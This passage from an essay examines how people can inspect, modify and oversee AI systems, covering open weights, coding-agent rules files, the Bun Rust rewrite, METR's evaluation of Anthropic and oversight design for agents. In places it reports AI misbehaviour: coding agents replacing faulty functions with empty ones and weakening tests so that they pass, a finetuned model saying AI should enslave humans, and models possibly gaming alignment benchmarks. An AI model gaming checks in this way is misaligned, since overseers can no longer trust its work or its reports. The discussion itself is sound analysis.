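*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes external inspectability, which is how far an observer or designer can examine a system, from external modifiability, which is how far they can change it. The paper mainly contrasts both with a system's access to itself, but the distinction is just as useful for comparing people. A loan applicant who has seen the lender's formula can inspect it but not modify it. A developer with a copy of a network's weights can modify the network extensively,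 though she can interpret very little of it.

It isn't obvious what counts as a neural network's source code. The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. Someone who adapts a finished model changes its weights, so for her the weights seem to qualify. The original developer may want a substantially different model, and would then change the training data or the training program and retrain. The GNU Project also doesn't count deliberately obscured code as source code. A network's weights are at least as hard to read, but the developer has no clearer version to hand over.

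Retraining a model without understanding it can have unintended effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to show the effect. The researchers discovered this by talking to the model, without reading its weights, but a developer who tested only the model's coding would have missed it.

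### What open weights permit

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. With the weights alone, the housing association could retrain the model, study its activations and keep using the same version for years. But it could not rebuild the model from scratch or check whether bad advice about boilers had come from the training data.

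Most developers of open models release only the weights or a little more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Some developers release more. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

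The value of this freedom depends partly on how good the available models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of leading open models on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

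Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models prepare more for the public tests.

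A lag of a few months hardly matters for questions about boilers. Hardware may be a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many people who are free to modify such a model would therefore have to rent machines or depend on an organisation that has them.

### Small adjustments and the feeling of control

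Most people will never retrain a model, but they may be able to adjust its answers. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to forecast students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. About three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles or change 10 of the 20 forecasts.

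The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a second study, about 70% of people who could adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust them. Yet adjustments of 2 percentiles could have reduced the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every one had been in the right direction. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were.

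Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) largely confirmed that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. They also tested choices about how the model was made, which are closer to redesign. People were more willing to use the model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could choose its inputs. Combining a choice about training with the ability to adjust forecasts did not make people more willing to use the model than either did alone.

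Slightly adjusting a model's answer gives a person a little real control over that answer but none over the next, because the model stays the same. The 2018 results suggest that people accept a model largely because they have some say, almost regardless of how much. This helped the participants, who made better forecasts because more of them used the model, but it could harm people who rely on a worse system. If Herbert, the personnel executive, could raise or lower each applicant's score by two points, he might feel more responsible for his decisions and trust the biased tool more, but April would still lose the job.

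### The rules people write for coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents have a stronger way to influence them. They keep standing instructions in files alongside their code, which the agents read before starting work. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to look for statements that matched Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and checked samples by hand. About 39% of the files and 62% of the projects had at least one such statement, though some may simply reflect good engineering practice.

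Accountability was the most common topic, appearing in 21% of files. Contestability, the ability to challenge what an AI system does, appeared in only 1%. Of 95 accountability files read closely, 60% required the agent to get a person's approval before going ahead, while 16% called for a person to review the result. Approval in advance lets people stop an action, but it doesn't show them whether the agent then did it properly.

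The instructions mostly protect people close to the work. In the sample that Gao and colleagues read, 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or contributors, and only 20% mentioned the software's users or society. The 93 files that addressed fairness covered matters such as translation and access for people with disabilities, and none mentioned discrimination. Some instructions made it harder for others to observe what had happened. Of 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, six had instructions for the agent to remove signs of AI involvement.

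Many of the rules reflect what programmers have learned from using agents. One project forbids its agent to remove tests or make them easier in order to pass them. Whoever wrote that rule needed to know that agents do this, but not why. The study did not test whether agents obey such rules. Programmers can enforce some rules with permission settings or scripts that block an action, but only 1.4% of the files with ethical content were of this kind. One such file blocked a command for discarding changes because the command had repeatedly destroyed people's work.

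### Redesigning a program without reading all of it

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the programming language Zig in a year. In May 2026 he directed AI agents that translated about 535,000 lines of the Zig code into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for the translation.

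On the Bun blog (2026), Sumner describes spending about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this discussion into a guide, which Sumner read. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote the code, two others saw only the changes and looked for reasons the code was wrong, and another made corrections. At first none of the new code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then kept correcting the code until it passed Bun's tests, which contain a million checks.

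The translation added more than a million lines, which would take one person about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner instead read samples of the output and changed the agents' instructions when something looked wrong. For example, the agents had made some errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and had added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Instructions were not enough for some tests that used up too much of the machine's capacity, so Sumner had the operating system impose limits.

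Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the tests had missed many bugs in the old code, so they were a poor reason to trust a million lines that nobody had reviewed. Kelley created Zig and so has a stake in the argument, as Sumner's employer does, but the objection is a good one. Rust's compiler partly addresses it by rejecting many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun, whether or not a test covers them.

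But this protection is incomplete. According to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, about 4% of the new code was in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks. The report also mentions 19 known cases where something that used to work had broken, all of which the developers said they had fixed. The new code had passed every test before the team adopted it, so the tests presumably missed these faults.

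The new version was still good enough for wide use. In July, Willison found it in an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026), and a stable version was released in August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026).

Sumner had considerable control over this redesign, and could detect many faults, trace them to their causes in the process, change the process and refuse to adopt the result. This control was strongest over behaviour that the tests and the compiler could check, and weakest over behaviour nobody had thought to test. Translation is an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Someone who asked agents for a new program would have to decide what counted as correct.

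Sumner's understanding of Bun still mattered a great deal, even though he didn't understand every new line. He drew on it for the guide, for the choice of samples and when he suspected that an empty function was a cheat. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thinks that such a project needs both an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Sumner also had the agents keep the old program's structure so that the team could still maintain the code.

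That knowledge may become outdated if agents keep making most of the changes. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 recorded changes by Bun's main software bot in the month before the August release, and 790 by Sumner. These counts don't show how much people read or understood, but the person who directs the next large redesign may know the program less well than Sumner knew the old version.

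### Why feeds leave users with few levers

People scrolling through a social media feed are in almost the opposite position to Sumner. They see the posts the system selects but can do little to change how it selects them, as Andrada and colleagues observed of Facebook. In a 2022 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky used data from more than 20,000 volunteers to test YouTube's controls. The "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 12% for the dislike button and 11% for "not interested".

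Users may not notice when such controls fail. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built an experimental feed with settings that worked for some people and had random effects for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results were not what they expected, they often blamed themselves. This mistake is easy to make with a feed because users can't see the posts it left out.

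Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations, and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict what someone will want to see.

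A choice is of limited use if the platform keeps undoing it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching back to the profiled version. Even when their choice lasts, users can only pick between the company's designs. They can't, for example, require Meta to give more weight to posts from close friends.

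Users also need to know how each option will affect them. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. They spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so someone who chose a chronological feed to avoid unreliable news might get more of it. The researchers found no significant change in the users' political attitudes.

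### Public input into a model's principles

Changing the settings on one account doesn't change the system for anyone else. Some AI companies have asked groups of people to help write the principles that guide a model's training. In Koch's terms, this changes the criterion used to judge the model's behaviour during training, which can affect every later answer. People can help without knowing anything about the model's weights, because the task requires opinions about how a model should behave.

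In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers merged similar statements, turned those with broad support into a list of principles, and trained a small model to follow them. About half the ideas overlapped with principles Anthropic had written itself. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and was about equally good at language and mathematics.

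The participants influenced the experimental model, but Anthropic decided whom to ask, how to turn the votes into principles and what to do with the results. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from various countries and changed some of its published rules for its models in response. Both companies could have ignored the answers. Public input gives people control only if they can insist on a change or at least make the company justify a refusal.

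### Should people be able to remove safeguards?

The GNU Project does not consider a program free if its users may make only the changes that someone else considers improvements. For an AI model, this freedom would include removing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model this way, and the developer can't recall the copies. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend this.

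This objection shows a limit of the case for free software, which is mainly about users' control over their own computing. If someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the change. This harm is also harder to prevent than harm from a bad setting in a single company's product, because the company can correct the setting for everyone at once.

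One reply, made by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in 2024, is that critics should count only the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This is a fair test, but its result can change as open models become more capable. Defenders of open weights also point out that keeping weights secret leaves the power to modify a model with a few companies, whose decisions about safeguards may be mistaken.

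Developers may be able to make some changes to a model harder. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so it never learned material that it would otherwise have to refuse to discuss. This material was much harder to teach it later than to teach models with ordinary safeguards, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

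A company can also give people power over a system at some levels without giving them the weights. The housing association needs to be able to correct the advice about boilers, test new versions before tenants use them and keep the old version until those tests are done. None of this requires removing the model's safeguards against helping with weapons. A researcher testing whether those safeguards work may need deeper access, and so may a community whose language no company has a commercial reason to support.

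## Must each person have access, or can others look on their behalf?

A researcher can test a model's safeguards on behalf of millions of users. Few of those users could do it themselves, and nobody has time to inspect every system they depend on. In one morning a person may rely on a water company, a lift, a blood-pressure pill and a bank's fraud filter without knowing how any of them works. The philosopher John Hardwig called this reliance epistemic dependence and argued in 1985 that it is often more rational than thinking for oneself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

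If physicists have to trust each other even for a single measurement, relying on other people's knowledge can't in itself be a failure of agency. Meaningful human control also allows this reliance, since tracing requires only one person in the chain to understand the system. But a person is much freer under some kinds of dependence than under others.

### What makes dependence compatible with agency

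A patient who lets an anaesthetist put her to sleep gives up control for two hours, but she decides whether to have the operation. She can get a second opinion beforehand and complain afterwards to a regulator that can bar the anaesthetist from practising. She exercises strong agency by choosing whom to depend on and on what terms. To choose well, she needs evidence about the anaesthetist, but she doesn't need to understand pharmacology.

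In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that help a layperson choose between experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. A layperson can use most of these without understanding the subject.

Such evidence helps the patient decide whom to believe, but it doesn't limit what a powerful person can do to her. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about that power. Pettit says one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could start tomorrow and nobody could stop him. A tax office does interfere, but it need not dominate taxpayers if they can effectively contest its decisions. To do that, they need grounds for disputing a decision, a channel for objecting,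 and a forum that will hear the objection properly. Pettit doesn't expect each citizen to do this alone, and he gives social movements an important role.

Suppose one company supplies the tool most employers in a city use to screen job applicants, and only that company can inspect or change it. The company could start marking down everyone with a career gap at any time. April, the applicant whom a biased tool rejected, would have no way to find out, so she would have no grounds to object even if a tribunal were ready to hear her. In Pettit's view, the company dominates her even if it never makes this change. An outside inspector could give her grounds to object without her having to read the code herself.

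The charge of domination depends on how easily people can avoid a system. The company might object that it has no power over anyone's choices, since employers can buy another tool and a company that alters its own product only changes an offer that nobody has to accept. This seems right for a chess app, and Pettit agrees that being able to leave protects people from domination. But here it is the employers who can leave, while April never chose the tool and would encounter it again at the next firm. The charge is therefore much more convincing for tools that screen or score people than for tools they can freely start and stop using.

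### When demands for openness damage expert work

One response to the company's power would be to open the tool to everyone. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned against such demands in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002. People who know that the public will read everything they write may shade the truth, as when a head teacher writes a reference so bland that it tells the reader nothing. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops this into a broader argument about experts, which runs roughly as follows:

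1. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow without similar training.
2. Public transparency requires experts to justify what they do in terms outsiders understand.
3. Experts can respond by inventing a simpler justification for what they were going to do anyway, or by doing only what they can justify simply.
4. The first response deceives the public, and the second wastes some of the expertise the public was relying on.

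O'Neill worried about deception, but Nguyen thinks the second response goes deeper because it changes what experts do and not just what they say. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that audits charities for donors. For much of its existence, its main measure was the share of donations that a charity spent on its own staff and administration. Low overheads appeal to donors in a hurry, but charities competing for better ratings cut their costs until they had too few people to do the work properly.

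If the public judged AI companies by a single safety score, the companies would likewise have a reason to train their models for that test. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

The best reply is to reject the second step, because transparency doesn't have to be aimed at the public. Nguyen distinguishes openness to the public from openness to other experts. An evaluator who can read a training log doesn't need the company to reduce it to a score, so the engineers can give their real reasons. Nguyen accepts that this would reduce the harm but not remove it. Nguyen also thinks intrusive scrutiny can be justified when the stakes and the danger of corruption are high, and a company with billions of dollars depending on its next model fits that description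 better than a small arts charity does.

However, if evaluators look on the public's behalf, the public must trust those evaluators, who decide how much of their own evidence to publish.

### Disclosure needs an audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that an organisation can release its code, procedures and documents and still not be transparent, because the people who matter may not understand them. They conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

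One of their examples of a model that went wrong comes from the British railways. In 2012 the government cancelled its award of the contract to run trains on the West Coast main line because officials had made mistakes in assessing the bids. Virgin had lost the contract and gone to court, and officials found the errors while preparing their defence. Virgin had the skill to see that something was wrong with the result and a great deal of money at stake, while few passengers had either.

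Delegated inspection is an attempt to find people with both the skill and the motive to criticise an AI system. People harmed by the system often want to criticise it but lack the skill. Part of Pamuk's worry about relying on company experts was that developers, though skilled, have less of a motive to criticise their own system.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters even to people who never use Anthropic's products, because faster progress leaves everyone less time to notice and respond to problems.

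Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews with staff and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model.

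METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%.

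METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the removed material.

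| Matter | What METR could examine | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress on benchmarks | Scores of released and unreleased models | METR's published estimates, and the performance of released models |
| Progress in algorithms, and other intermediate measures | Internal data | Only that METR had seen such data |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Internal analyses | Only that METR had seen such analyses |
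| Split of computing power between safety and capabilities | Nothing conclusive, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | Nothing |

The gap in the first row is larger than it looks, because the case for a lasting increase in speed depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting increase.

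### Judging the evaluator

A member of the public who can't check the evidence herself can still use the kinds of evidence Goldman listed to judge whether METR deserves her trust. METR's record is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

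The November work included a similar check on Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have noticed the difference between the two versions, because that requires reading both.

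METR's ties to AI companies give some reason to doubt its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of METR's staff, and that METR is too small for the job anyway. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they are still conflicts of interest.

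The redactions weaken the other kinds of evidence most. Outside experts can't agree or disagree with an argument when they haven't seen its main support. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists could form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of that. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

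Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could speed up the whole industry. But the secrecy also benefits the company by protecting it from competitors, and the reason applies to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to more people in confidence. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not rule out a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

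Byrne's distinction seems right. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in CK's credit case. But a committee of MPs would need expert help to read the report, or it would be another audience without the skill to criticise it. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. Anthropic could not simply decline a subpoena.

### Proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies

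The arrangement with METR is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

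American politicians have proposed firmer arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House task force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also described three bills, either before Congress or in preparation, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. However, it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

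Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. These rules might help prevent a catastrophe, but they would not help April.

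### Conditions for good delegation

Inspectors need to be independent of the company, and a rule that payment can't depend on the results is not enough to ensure this. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen didn't need to be paid extra for a favourable audit, because it already had a strong incentive to keep Enron as a client. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs access, and it has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator can be more independent if the company can neither choose it nor dismiss it.

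The expertise an investigator needs depends on the harm. METR's staff know how to measure what a model can do, but finding out whether a hiring tool is biased requires someone who understands employment discrimination. The number of investigators also matters, since two and a half people can investigate only a few questions at a time at a large company.

The inspectors should also decide what to look at, within limits that the company can't change midway. The investigation of the Post Office's Horizon software shows what can happen otherwise. In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate sub-postmasters' complaints. It then refused to give them its full legal files on the cases, and in 2015 it ended their contract. A court established that the software was unreliable more than four years later.

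A duty to report has to specify who receives what. One workable arrangement would be to publish the findings, the methods and a list of everything the company withheld, and give the full evidence in confidence to a public body with the power to act on it. The company's rivals would learn little, engineers could still give their real reasons, and someone besides the evaluator could check the conclusions.

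Finally, people affected by a system need a way to start an inspection. METR's assessment answered an important question, but no user or job applicant could have requested it. American workplace law offers a model. A worker who believes that a violation of safety rules threatens physical harm can write to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which must inspect the workplace if it finds reasonable grounds and must explain its decision in writing if it doesn't. Under a similar rule for hiring tools, April would need reasonable grounds to suspect that the tool was biased, but not proof. She could perhaps gather those grounds with other rejected applicants. Somebody with the necessary skill and access would then have to inspect the tool.

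## How can AI systems be designed to preserve human agency?

An inspector can check April's hiring tool only if its developer kept the right records, and Herbert can sensibly overrule it only if something on his screen gives him a reason to. Designers decide what the tool records and displays long before anyone complains. Their options depend on how people use the system. Someone who works through a tool step by step can at least look at each output as it arrives, but someone who gives a whole job to an AI agent usually can't, because the agent may act hundreds of times before they look.

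### Showing the workings at the right time

Andrada and colleagues recommend that any AI system people use constantly offer some of both kinds of transparency. It should be easy to act through and let people see into it when they want to reconsider how they use it. They think many personalised products offer only the first kind, but they don't conclude that designers should expose everything all the time.

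An AI writing assistant could wait for a quiet moment to show details, just as a navigation app can save them for the planning stage. While its user types, it might offer phrases that she can accept with one key. On Friday it might show her what share of the week's sentences it had supplied, which kinds of phrase she had accepted most often, and how to turn each kind off. She would learn about her own habits as well as the software. Andrada and colleagues mention fitness trackers as an existing example, since people often exercise agency by using them to monitor and change their habits.

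The company bears most of the cost, because it has to build and maintain a second view that many users may never open. It also has little reason to make that view inviting if it profits when people accept more suggestions. The recommendation rests on conceptual analysis, not on an experiment showing that people with both views make better choices. YouTube's weak feed controls suggest that the settings also have to work.

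### Outputs that work like road signs

A shopper with a smart trolley has to decide at the shelf, so Wheeler looks for a display somewhere between a tool that nobody notices and one that interrupts. He takes his model from Heidegger's discussion of signs. A driver heading for Edinburgh Castle sees a sign pointing right. She notices it without stopping to study it, and she knows she must use her own skill to make the turn. If she thought the castle was on the left, she can also notice the conflict and decide whether to trust the sign or her own sense of direction.

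Wheeler's evidence comes from a supermarket study that Kalnikaitė, Bird and Rogers published in 2013. They built a device that clips onto a trolley and scans barcodes. The number of lights showed how far a product had travelled, their colour showed whether it was organic, and a small face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers found the device easy to use and said it didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternative products when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy.

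Shoppers clearly noticed the display and acted on it, but this only partly supports Wheeler's view that their slower pace shows they were in a position to assess it critically. Someone who looks for another brand after seeing an unhappy face is trusting the display, not questioning it. Shoppers also looked at fewer alternatives after a happy face, so a wrongly happy face, like a healthy rating for a sugary cereal bar, would be the hardest error to catch. The device wasn't a neural network, and Wheeler describes the proposal as speculative.

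A sign helps most when its reader already has an opinion about the way, because a visitor who has no idea where the castle is will follow a wrong sign as readily as a right one.

### Warnings, roles, practice and friction

Buijsman and colleagues propose four measures to protect the competence and values of people who make decisions with AI. They expect little from current techniques for explaining AI outputs, because in the studies they cite, explanations did not help people reject more wrong outputs or accept more right ones. Explanations did help in a more recent case, with law-school questions answered using ChatGPT-5, but there people could check the argument for themselves.

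Their first measure is to warn the user when she has more reason than usual to doubt the tool. Software can often detect that a case is unlike its training data and tell her so. A warning can also supply a fact that the tool ignored. NarxCare, an American system, uses the medicine purchases of a patient who asks for opioids to predict whether the patient might be addicted. Those purchases can include painkillers for a dog. If the software marked prescriptions from vets, a doctor could see an innocent explanation for a high score.

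Warnings take up attention, and many will be false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 cases are unusual, and that a tool is wrong about 20% of the unusual cases and 2% of the others. A warning on every unusual case would catch 10 errors, but the other 40 warnings would concern correct answers, and 19 errors among the ordinary cases would get no warning. A user who learns that four warnings in five are false may start to ignore them. Buijsman and colleagues say their proposal still lacks empirical evidence. The apartment-price experiments offer some support, because people corrected a badly wrong valuation more when they were warned that the apartment was unusual.

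A better division of work may make some warnings unnecessary. People tend to do badly when their main job is to correct a machine that is usually right. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which consultants did 23% worse at solving problems when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. They also cite research in which drivers who trusted a self-driving car more took longer to react. Drivers' reactions did not slow down when they did the driving and the car only gave hints, by changing the pressure in the accelerator pedal and nudging the steering wheel.

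In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues tested replacing one of them with an AI system. The radiologist and the AI worked independently, and a woman went on to further assessment if either flagged something suspicious. This saved a lot of work and detected cancer better than the usual arrangement. The radiologist never saw the AI's result while reading, and so kept practising the whole skill of reading mammograms.

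Separate roles have the best evidence of the four measures, though the studies measured performance rather than agency. But a person still has to do the whole task, which limits the savings. Some jobs can't be split this way. For example, a programmer and a coding assistant have to work on the same code. People may also have less freedom than their role suggests. Doctors can formally disagree with NarxCare, but those who prescribe more than it advises may get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licences.

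Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, much as pilots and doctors have to keep their skills up to date, but they know of no results showing whether this would work. Using an AI tool may not be enough practice on its own. In a study by Darvishi and colleagues, students gave each other specific and relevant feedback while an AI tool prompted them, but their comments became shorter and more generic once they lost the prompts.

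Practice takes working time, so employers would have to decide which skills are worth practising. Mental arithmetic usually isn't, because calculators are reliable. In tests, airline pilots had more trouble recognising failed instruments than flying by hand, which suggests concentrating on the skills that people need when automation fails. By analogy, a programmer might gain more from an hour of finding errors in code than from an hour of writing it.

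The last measure, positive friction, adds a small obstacle to the software and is meant to protect people's values. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Their posts tended to match the model's bias, and so did the opinions they expressed afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their view, and 30% when it didn't. Positive friction might make such influence easier to notice. For example, a writing assistant could ask users to write down their opinion before it offers any text.

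Friction takes time and patience, and people will learn to click past a question that appears every day, so it is probably best saved for decisions with lasting effects. Buijsman and colleagues say that its value for reflection needs more testing. They would combine it with systems that adapt to each user's values, especially when today's mostly Western models represent those values poorly. But adaptation requires personal data, and a system that always fits its user's values may give her fewer reasons to reconsider them.

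### When an agent acts too often for anyone to check

These measures are much less useful to someone who never sees the individual outputs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging or declining meetings, and referring some items to her. If it handled 40 an hour for eight hours, checking each one for 30 seconds would take her two hours and 40 minutes a day, and she might as well answer much of the mail herself. If she read only a monthly summary, she would learn about harm after it had happened.

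Baum and colleagues argue that people also need to oversee the agent before it acts, by deciding which reasons it should respond to. They build on the tracking condition of meaningful human control and on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's 2020 distinction between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason is closely tied to a single action, such as braking now because a pedestrian is stepping out. A distal reason is broader and covers a longer period, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly, a professional commitment or a rule about confidentiality. A self-driving car can respond well to every pedestrian and still drive in a way that doesn't suit a passenger who cares more about safety than speed.

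An agent can have a good immediate reason for each action and still neglect its user's broader aims. Suppose that in one week the leader's secretary agent receives 30 meeting requests from journalists and collaborators and declines three. It also receives 10 from students and declines eight. Each refusal makes sense, because students tend to ask at short notice, when other people have already taken the free slots. But the leader considers supervising students one of her main duties, and she would be horrified to learn that the agent had declined most of their requests.

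A human secretary would probably have known this from working in the department, and could have asked if in doubt. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on an agent to acquire such background knowledge, so the leader has to write down her distal reasons.

### Setting an agenda and revising it

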